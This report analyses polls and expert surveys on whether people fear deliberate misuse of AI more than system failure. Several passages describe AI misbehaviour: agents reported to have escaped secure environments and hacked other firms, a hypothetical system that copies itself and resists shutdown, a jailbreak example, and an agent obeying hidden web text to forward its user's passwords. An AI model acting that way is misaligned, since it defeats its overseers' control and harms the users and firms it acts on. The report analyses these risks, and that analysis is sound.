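# Why people fear the misuse of AI more than its failure

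## What counts as misuse and what counts as system failure

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of American adults said they were more concerned about humans using artificial intelligence (AI) to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many AI researchers also worry more about misuse. This ranking matters because governments and AI companies have limited money and staff for making AI safer, and fear may influence where they use those resources. Judging whether the ranking is sound requires knowing what counts as misuse and what counts as system failure, and much harm counts as both.

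Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that write text, produce images or code, and answer questions on almost any subject. An AI agent is such a system that can also act with little supervision, for instance by browsing the web, running programs or sending messages.

*Misuse* means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, describes criminals who clone the voices of executives and relatives to trick people into sending money. *Careless use* means that a person uses the system wrongly or relies on it too much, without intending harm. An example is a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and files the brief without checking that the cases exist.

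*System failure* is harm that nobody intended and that comes from the AI system itself, through accident or misalignment. In an *accident*, the system errs or breaks down, as when a chatbot cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. In *misalignment*, the system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked other firms.

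*Loss of control* is misalignment so severe that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Examples are hypothetical, such as an AI system that copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and keeps running after the developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. They found that experts disagreed widely about the future, with some calling such scenarios implausible and others thinking they could end in human extinction.

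*Structural risk* arises from how AI changes incentives and power, with no single culprit or fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from attack as long as enough of its missiles and submarines would survive to strike back. If AI helps a rival track them, the state loses that confidence, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government has a reason to escalate first. A war could start this way even if nobody had misused an AI system and every system had worked.

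### How researchers divide the risks

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about AI risks, most people in the field sorted them into accidents and misuse. They objected that people using these categories consider only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system behaves unexpectedly, and so direct remedies only at the user or the engineer. They proposed adding a structural perspective for situations where the risk would stay about the same even if any one person had behaved differently. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose trains ran as their designers intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one reading, still disputed by historians, helped to bring on the war and widen it.

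Their account of a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars is more relevant. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. One can accurately call the crash an accident, the result of a reckless decision, or the product of career and market pressure. It is therefore more useful to ask what part structure played in every case than to treat structure as a separate category for some cases.

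The word "accident" can sound like an excuse. Readers argued about this under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One placed negligence, where nobody wants the harm but somebody should have prevented it, between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" was what suggested that nobody was to blame, though he granted that "accident" can also suggest this when the discussion isn't about a product. His point seems right, at least for products, and it separates whether somebody is to blame from whether they meant harm.

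Bengio and colleagues use a three-way division with different names. Malicious use covers fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society, and the report examines two of them, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for dangers specific to the most capable models.) They warn that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Careless use, for example, has no chapter. False answers come under malfunctions, but automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without enough scrutiny, comes under human autonomy. The chapter on manipulation is under malicious use but also discusses companion chatbots that make users dependent without anybody having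 planned it.

A third approach starts from causes. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. For each they asked whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system goes into use. Crossing the first two questions gives a grid into which most of the basic terms fit, if only roughly:

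| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Human cause | Misuse | Careless use, developers' mistakes |
| AI cause | Misalignment | Accident |

The fit is rough because harm counts as "intentional" in this scheme whenever it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An employer who replaces staff with software, expecting layoffs, causes harm intentionally but without malice. An AI system that deceives its testers to reach its goal also counts, even if every human involved wanted the opposite. Structural risk fits in none of the squares. Slattery and colleagues coded 21 percent of the risks as "Other", either because the original framework was vague about the cause or because the harm came from humans and AI together. They add that the frameworks rarely had any theory of how humans and AI interact.

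### Three cases that can go either way

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a script to impersonate a bank, and the chatbot refuses. The criminal then gets the script by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and a victim pays. Getting around a system's safeguards with such prompts is called jailbreaking. This looks like misuse because the criminal meant harm from the start. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, with incorrect or harmful results. The case fits that definition too, because the developer built the chatbot to refuse such requests.

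The two readings point to different remedies. Arresting the criminal prevents this fraud, but if the developer repairs the refusal, the criminal may commit it anyway with another tool. The weight the failure deserves depends on how much the chatbot added to the help the criminal could have found elsewhere, which researchers call marginal risk. The failure reading is much weaker if the criminal downloads an open-weight model, whose inner settings anyone can copy and alter, and removes its safeguards, because the software then does what its user wants.

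Misuse and system failure also overlap among the most dangerous risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. One was weapons and cyberattacks, which requires a human attacker. Another was dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers concede that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

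Prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, is harder to classify. For example, a user sends an agent to compare prices on several websites. An attacker has hidden text on one of them telling any visiting agent to forward its user's passwords, and the agent does so. This can be classed as misuse by the attacker, although the attacker never had an account on the system and worked through a task set by someone else. It can also be classed as an accident, because the agent treated part of a web page as an order. One could even blame the user for trusting an agent with passwords.

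Bengio and colleagues discuss such hijackings in their chapter on reliability, in a box about deliberate attacks, and say more about AI systems as targets in their chapter on cyberattacks. They note that these attacks are particularly hard to defend against because the text comes from sources that neither the user nor the developer controls. A hijacking also resembles misalignment, since the agent acts against its user's wishes, but it serves the attacker's aim. Whoever deserves the blame, much of the remedy is still likely to be engineering, because a developer can change the agent and may never find the attacker.

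In the medical case, no one intends harm. A user describes chest pain, a chatbot answers confidently that it is indigestion, and the user stays at home. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. The case is an accident if the answer is at fault, or careless use if the user's trust is at fault. The Repository has one category for false or misleading information and another for overreliance and unsafe use, whose description mentions medical emergencies. *Astra* (2026), a risk framework with a similar causal coding, also separates the two. It classes a healthcare bot's misinformation as unintentional harm caused by poor data, and over-reliance as a risk that arises in use.

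The medical case is misuse only in a looser sense of the word, but people do use it that way. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked AI researchers what worried them most. The survey team coded "malicious use", "misuse" and "uncritical use" separately, and defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use. By that definition, the patient misused the chatbot. But the team's own example of misuse, "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", could easily be about malice. Karanam observes that people in AI policy often refer to misuse but rarely define it, and that the researchers themselves left intentions unclear.

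The sorting rule can change the result. If intent is the test, the jailbreak and the hijacking are misuse and the medical error is not. A developer looking for something to repair could treat all three as failures, and a survey coder who defines misuse as any bad use could count all three as misuse. Intent is the best test for studying this ranking, because the fear is of people who mean harm. A survey that leaves "misuse" undefined may therefore record a fear of carelessness as a fear of malice.

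### Perceived risk and the ways a ranking can be right

Such surveys measure *perceived risk*, or how dangerous people judge something to be. Risk is usually defined as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a person can be badly wrong about either. Surveys of experts also measure perceptions. Karanam values the researchers' answers as evidence of current concerns, not as predictions. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe their panel's probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. A forced-choice question shows which danger a person considers the greater concern, but not how much they fear either one, so someone terrified of both and someone mildly bothered by both can give the same answer.

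An order of fears is *well calibrated* if it matches the risks, and it can do so by at least three standards.

By the simplest standard, harm so far, fear of misuse should come first if misuse has caused more deaths and done more damage to people's health, finances and dignity than system failure has. This standard needs no forecasting, but it needs good records, and Bengio and colleagues note that many victims of AI-enabled fraud are too embarrassed to report it. The standard also gives no weight to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

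Expected future harm fills that gap. It is calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an invented example, one hazard has a 90 percent chance of killing 1,000 people over the next decade and otherwise kills nobody, so its expected toll is 900. Another has a 1 percent chance of killing 1 million, so its expected toll is 10,000. Past records would probably make the first hazard look worse, but the second is about eleven times as bad in expectation. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, under which organizations rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion. However, the probabilities of unprecedented events are largely judgment. Some harm may also be counted twice, because the same powerful model can raise the expected harm from both misuse and misalignment.

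The last standard is to direct effort where it would prevent the most harm. Suppose another $10 million could either halve the expected deaths from the common hazard, saving 450 lives, or cut those from the rare hazard by 1 percent, saving 100. The money should then go to the common hazard, even though it is the smaller risk, contrary to the proportional rule. A real comparison would also have to consider how much work others already do on each problem and who is able to act. The best place to intervene may not be the link in the chain of events that people blame. A rule against running test cars with the emergency brake off might have prevented the Uber death, without anyone first having to decide whether it was an accident.

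## What polls of the public show

### A choice between two fears

In one forced-choice question in a national poll, 52 percent of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Quinnipiac University released the poll on September 30, 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents had set off a public debate. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion. Among those who picked one of the two answers, about 61 percent chose misuse.

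In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 33 percent named agents as the greater concern, so at least 40 percent of adults worried about survival but didn't choose agents. Some of them may have pictured a person using AI to make a weapon, because the survival question didn't specify how the threat would arise. Others probably feared runaway agents but feared human misuse of AI more.

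Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The numbers show only that many more Americans put this worry first, not how much stronger the worry is.

The options did not include ordinary accidents, careless use or job loss. Someone whose main fear is that a hospital's software will misread a scan had to choose between two answers about harm to humanity or give no opinion. The answer about humans was broad. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some of the 52 percent who chose it may have been thinking of executives rather than criminals. Layoffs made only to save money aren't misuse in the strict sense, but a worried employee may still see them as humans using AI to do harm.

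### Rating each danger separately

When people rate each danger separately, the gap nearly disappears. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, with part of the funding from the accounting firm KPMG. People said how concerned they were about 13 possible harms, and whether they had personally experienced or observed each one. These are seven of the 13, with "concerned" meaning at least to a moderate extent:

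| Possible harm | Concerned (%) | Experienced or observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85 | 44 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82 | 52 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 | 54 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 |

"System failure" here seems to mean breakdowns, since inaccurate outcomes are listed separately. The gap between system failure and manipulation or harmful use is only 2 percentage points. Even the gap between cybersecurity and inaccurate outcomes is 8 points, well short of the 19 points in the Quinnipiac poll.

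More respondents had encountered inaccurate outcomes and system failures than cybersecurity problems or manipulation, although cybersecurity and manipulation concerned them more. The pattern is weaker if misinformation counts as misuse. Gillespie and colleagues describe it as AI "used to spread misleading or false information and deepfakes", and 52 percent had encountered it, almost as many as had encountered inaccurate outcomes.

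The survey results don't establish that people fear the wrong thing, for two reasons. People notice a wrong answer more easily than a successful manipulation, which works best when the target never finds out, so the 40 percent for manipulation may be too low. The survey also counts encounters regardless of how bad they were, so a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours counts as much as a scam that empties a bank account.

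Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, and 53 percent said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Just 15 percent agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, while 49 percent disagreed. When asked directly, 69.5 percent agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences.

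Misuse had a clearer lead in a smaller study. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking carried out in October 2025. Participants saw 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples.

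Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job loss fourth. The top three scored clearly higher than the 12 concerns below job loss, which included handing more and more decisions to AI and the arrival of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically everything). Still, every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above "somewhat concerned".

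The top three concerns all largely involve people using AI against other people, so this is good evidence that the ranking isn't purely a product of forced choice. The evidence is limited, though, because the sample was small and came from the researchers' own recruitment platform, and none of the 16 concerns was that AI might get things wrong.

Travis M. also found that people who worry about one AI risk, such as scams, tend to worry about others, such as superintelligence. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. The Quinnipiac question is therefore unlikely to have divided the country into one camp afraid of people and another afraid of machines.

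### Answers in people's own words

Misuse ranks lower among people's concerns when pollsters don't suggest it. For Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), pollsters asked Americans to describe in their own words how they thought AI was unsafe, and analysts grouped people by the concern they expressed most strongly. Misinformation, mistakes and false output came first with 21 percent, followed by malicious use with 14 percent and a lack of control and regulation with 12 percent. Deepfakes and impersonation drew 8 percent, as did AI becoming autonomous.

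In a rough grouping of these answers, misuse accounts for 22 percent (malicious use and deepfakes) and system failure for 29 percent (mistakes and autonomous AI), or 36 percent with the 7 percent who mentioned bias. Failure leads by this count, but the largest category seems to mix the two. One person in it complained of having received incorrect information from AI several times, which is an accident. Another wrote that it is too easy to spread misinformation, which sounds more like a complaint about people. If a sixth of that category belonged under misuse, the two sides would be level before counting bias.

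"Control" is just as ambiguous. Most people Civiqs placed in that category wanted more oversight of AI companies, and several accused the companies of putting profit before safety. Researchers use "loss of control" for a different worry, that people will become unable to control AI systems themselves.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, also from 2025, reports a different order for a similar question. Pew asked people to rate the risks of AI for society, then asked the 57 percent who rated them as high or very high for their main reason. Of that group, 27 percent said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18 percent mentioned the effect on accurate information, and 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI. Only 11 percent, or about 6 percent of all adults,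 mentioned crime or other nefarious uses.

The two surveys' results may differ partly because of the wording. "Unsafe" makes people think of a product that malfunctions or that a criminal could exploit, while "risks for society" makes them think of schools and human relationships. People also answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so someone who complains about wrong answers might still consider terrorism the greater danger on seeing a list.

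In YouGov's open-ended interviews with Americans, more people raised the theme of "AI misuse and harms" than social impact, although social impact came up more times overall. YouGov also rated misuse and harms as the most emotionally charged topic. Because the theme covers harms in general as well as misuse, it is unclear how many of the people who raised it had bad actors in mind.

### Where job loss fits in

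In some polls, people fear other harms more than misuse or system failure. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude chatbot, published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Participants marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. The most common fear was job loss, with 64 percent at least somewhat worried, followed by cognitive dependency, or people losing the ability to think for themselves, with 56 percent, and misinformation with 52 percent. Job loss was also the most common fear in every state.

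Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see the technology's risks. But YouGov collected the answers, and fear of mass unemployment is inconvenient for Anthropic to publicize.

The survey also supports the ranking of misuse over misalignment. Americans cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic gives no percentages for these four harms, but its other figures limit how far apart they can be. A majority described themselves as "not worried" about all but three of the 20 harms, and at least a quarter of Americans worried about each one. Between 25 and 50 percent therefore worried about each harm below the top three, so criminal use leads rogue AI by less than 25 points, and possibly by much less.

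People who rely on AI more tend to worry about it less. About a fifth of people who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it. Of people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent feared job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use AI at all. Users may have learned what the systems can't do, or people who were never much afraid may have been the first to try them.

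Job loss is not always the top concern, however. It ranked behind cybersecurity and manipulation in the 47-country study and fourth in Clearer Thinking's poll. Only 9 percent of people in the Civiqs poll gave it as their main reason for calling AI unsafe. In October 2026, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults. According to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, while 65 percent feared significant job losses.

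Expecting job losses is also different from fearing for one's own job. In March 2026, 7 in 10 Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would cut jobs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 29 percent of people surveyed at about the same time worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, although another 30 percent were not working. When Annenberg asked in June and July about AI's likely effect on different parts of American life, 69 percent expected harm to privacy, 61 percent to children's safety online, and 58 percent to jobs. These categories don't separate misuse from failure, so a stolen password and a leak caused by a faulty program would both fall under privacy.

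### How the question shapes the answer

A forced-choice question can turn a slight preference into a wide gap. Suppose 60 of 100 people rate their concern about misuse at 4 out of 5 and about system failure at 3, and the other 40 do the reverse. A pollster who counts every rating of 3 or more as concern will report that all 100 are concerned about both dangers, but will report a 60 to 40 lead for misuse if the same people have to choose. Something like this could explain why misuse is 2 points ahead in one survey and 19 points ahead in another, although the two surveys also differ in date, country and wording.

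The format can even hide a fear that is stronger on average. Suppose sixty people rate their fear of misuse at 3 and of system failure at 2, while forty rate system failure at 5 and misuse at 1. People would choose misuse as the greater fear by 60 to 40, but the average rating would be 3.2 for system failure and 2.2 for misuse. The Quinnipiac figures alone can't rule this out, but it seems unlikely. The fears were closely correlated in Clearer Thinking's data, so few people there can have been terrified of one danger and indifferent to the rest.

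Two polls from September 2026 show the difference between having a fear and ranking it first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac reported that a third were more concerned about autonomous agents than about humans. These results are compatible because people in the CBS poll could express one worry without giving up another.

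When people rate each concern separately, the results depend on which concerns are listed. At least four of the 16 on Clearer Thinking's list involve people turning AI against others, through misinformation, scams, authoritarian control and weaponized drones, so misuse had several chances to rank near the top. Two more were about bias, and two were about AI surpassing people or taking over their decisions. The list left out inaccuracy, which concerned 77 percent of respondents in the 47-country study.

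Splitting a danger into several items makes it look less important when each person counts only once. Civiqs separated deepfakes from other malicious use, so misuse came second with 14 percent. Had the two been combined, misuse would have tied with mistakes at 22 percent. An analyst who wanted misuse to look important could list many examples of it in a rating survey, or combine them all into one category in an open-ended survey. These choices can affect the results even when nobody intends them to.

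The word "misinformation" is a particular problem because it ranks near the top in almost every poll but doesn't always mean the same thing. Clearer Thinking's definition mentions deepfakes and swarms of bots, and its longer description is about Russian propaganda. Civiqs puts misinformation in the same category as honest mistakes. Counting it as misuse usually puts misuse in the lead, while counting it as error can often reverse the order.

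Answers also depend on whose safety a pollster asks about. In Clearer Thinking's poll, 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives. Eom and colleagues found that 49 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 percent considered it that risky for themselves. Quinnipiac asked about harm to "humanity", which is an even larger group than society. A wrong diagnosis or a canceled booking usually hurts one person at a time, so that wording would have given people little reason to choose accidents even if they had been an option.

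The size of the gap varies widely between polls, but its direction is more consistent when misuse is compared with autonomous AI. Misuse ranked higher in Quinnipiac's forced choice, in the separate ratings from Anthropic and Clearer Thinking, and in the Civiqs poll, where malicious use alone drew 14 percent and autonomous AI drew 8 percent. Misuse leads everyday errors only slightly in the 47-country study and does not lead them in the open-ended answers.

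### Whether the ranking moved in 2026

No poll directly shows whether concern about misuse rose or fell relative to concern about failure during the year. Quinnipiac compared its question about daily life with an earlier poll but gave no earlier figure for the choice between humans and agents. The closest comparison is Anthropic's survey from the end of 2025, in which misuse also ranked higher. Because that survey used separate ratings, it can't show whether the gap grew or shrank.

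Attitudes to AI in general did become more negative, mostly before the spring of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. It was almost unchanged in September, at 53 percent. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026.

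The Annenberg Public Policy Center offers the best check on the period after that because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, first in February or March and again in June or July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The second round ended on July 19, before anything that happened in late summer could affect the answers.

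Fear of AI acting by itself was widespread by the autumn. Besides the CBS result, a Politico poll in September found that 17 percent of Americans considered it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*, another 20 percent called the risk seriously high and about a third called it moderate. YouGov had already recorded growing concern during 2025 that AI could end the human race.

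Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this of protecting workers. Preventing misuse was not among the priorities that Fortune lists, so the answer about control doesn't establish that fear had shifted from misuse to misalignment. People also don't necessarily have one or the other in mind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the reporters that job loss was his first concern and then brought up the robots in *The Terminator*.

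The 73 percent who saw a high risk of hacking in the October poll by ABC News and its partners are just as hard to classify. A year earlier, most people would probably have pictured a criminal with a new tool. But by October 2026 AI models had broken into real companies' systems without anyone telling them to, so some people may have been thinking of the models themselves. Those break-ins were already public when Quinnipiac released its poll, and they may have made more people afraid of agents, but not enough to put agents ahead of humans.

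## What researchers, experts and officials worry about most

### AI researchers

When AI researchers name their greatest worry, more of them name deliberate harm than misalignment. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give the full results of the University College London survey that Karanam discussed. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 people wrote an answer. These are ten of the 51 categories the team used:

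| Greatest worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Performance (errors and unreliability) | 4.0 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Overuse | 3.3 |
| Uncritical use | 3.0 |

The team sorted the answers by hand after software that groups similar texts proved unhelpful. One researcher went through a tenth of them and came up with 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares overlap. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Those four shares add up to 26.8 percent, so few answers can have mentioned more than one of these kinds of bad use.

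Whether deliberate harm ranks above system failure overall depends on the "misuse" category, which mixes malice with carelessness. Without it, malicious use, manipulation and fraud total at most 13.4 percent, compared with at most 11.4 percent for performance, alignment and existential risk, or 15.9 percent with bias included. If all the "misuse" was deliberate, deliberate harm rises to 23.3 percent, well ahead of system failure. How misinformation is classified could also change which ranks higher. The team described it as AI spreading false or misleading content, which can happen by accident, but their sample answer is about fake videos that influence how people vote.

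Deliberate harm has a clearer lead over misalignment. Alignment and existential risk together come to at most 7.4 percent, less than the 10.6 percent for malicious use. Three smaller categories may also contain fears of misalignment: advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding them brings the total to at most 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. That total is probably too high, because some answers fall into several categories and others are vague. Still, comparing malicious use with existential risk alone (3.4 percent) exaggerates the gap.

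Some researchers compared the two dangers. One was worried about bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations using AI far short of superintelligence for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. The team classified this answer as malicious use, although they had described that category as harm by criminals or members of the public. As with the Quinnipiac question, some of the fear of people misusing AI may be distrust of powerful institutions.

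O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field, which they think concentrates on speculative, long-term dangers. The survey question doesn't fully support that reading, because a researcher who thinks AI could well cause human extinction may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The answers do show that few researchers put extinction first. About half of the sample agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can, is inevitable. Even in that group, only 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, and 2 percent named hype. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent.

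The survey has weaknesses. The team invited 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written AI papers posted online between 2020 and early 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the team analyzed responses from only 4,260, about 4.3 percent of those invited. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. The survey was also offered only in English. Its age matters more, because the researchers answered two years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and some might now answer differently.

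The team also gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups' top three choices were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but those based in Britain answered in broadly the same way as the others.

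Researchers and the public disagreed much more about whether AI is worth the risk. Only 9 percent of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1 percent of researchers, thought AI could not improve people's lives at all. Pew Research Center found a similar difference in optimism between 1,013 AI experts and the American public, although both groups wanted more regulation.

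### Specialists in AI risk

A researcher's greatest worry doesn't show how likely or how severe they think the harm is. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts for both, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. This lets people correct a misunderstanding without publicly contradicting an eminent colleague. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

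For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. Its thresholds for physical and financial harm were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
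| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Suppose an expert gives 10 of 100 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives an average severity of 3.15. The researchers then averaged the panel's answers.

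A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion would count as "catastrophic" even if it killed nobody. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that. They concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be far worse than 1 million deaths.

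Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short on purpose, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030:

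| Risk | Business as usual (%) | Pragmatic mitigations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Power centralization | 18.0 | 11 |
| Misalignment | About 17 | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 7 |

Misuse in the form of weapons and cyberattacks is about 4 points ahead of misalignment, a difference too small to establish which risk the experts consider greater. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, which includes the estimate for misalignment. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different people. Of the 272 panelists, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. The gap could exist only because specialists in weapons are more alarmed about their own subject than specialists in misalignment are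 about theirs.

The panel also took accidents seriously. One of the five risks with the highest average severity was false information, which the researchers defined as AI *inadvertently* producing or spreading falsehoods. Its average severity was 3.44, almost the same as the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, the most feared kind of misuse, but its chance of catastrophe was much lower, at 12.8 percent. The experts apparently expected false information to do a lot of damage without often reaching the top of the severity scale.

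The study also covers another kind of accident, which it calls "lack of capability or robustness". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same researchers, describes this as AI that fails to perform reliably when conditions vary, particularly in critical uses. It was not among the five most severe risks, but experts gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations, the same range as misalignment.

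### Why dangerous capabilities belong to both sides

Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, to include both misuse and system failure, so its ranking doesn't show which of the two experts fear more. The risk covers an AI system's ability to do things such as deceive, hack, design weapons and copy itself. For example, a criminal could use an AI system that can find an unknown flaw in a power company's software, but the system could also exploit the flaw on its own while pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

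Adding this category to either side would therefore put that side ahead. The experts' comments don't make clear which side it belongs on. One wrote that the potential for "catastrophic misuse" would remain even with safety measures in place, but the category also covers unintended harm.

In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers caution against combining the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For instance, an AI system that helped a government attack another country's power grid could count as both a dangerous capability and a cyberattack. If a company had released it too early to beat its rivals, it could also count under competitive dynamics.

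### What experts choose as their top concerns

Besides rating the risks they knew about, all the experts chose up to three risks from the list of 24 that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent selected. Power centralization followed at 23.5 percent, then the category of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale at 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 percent. Misalignment and lack of robustness were not in the top five.

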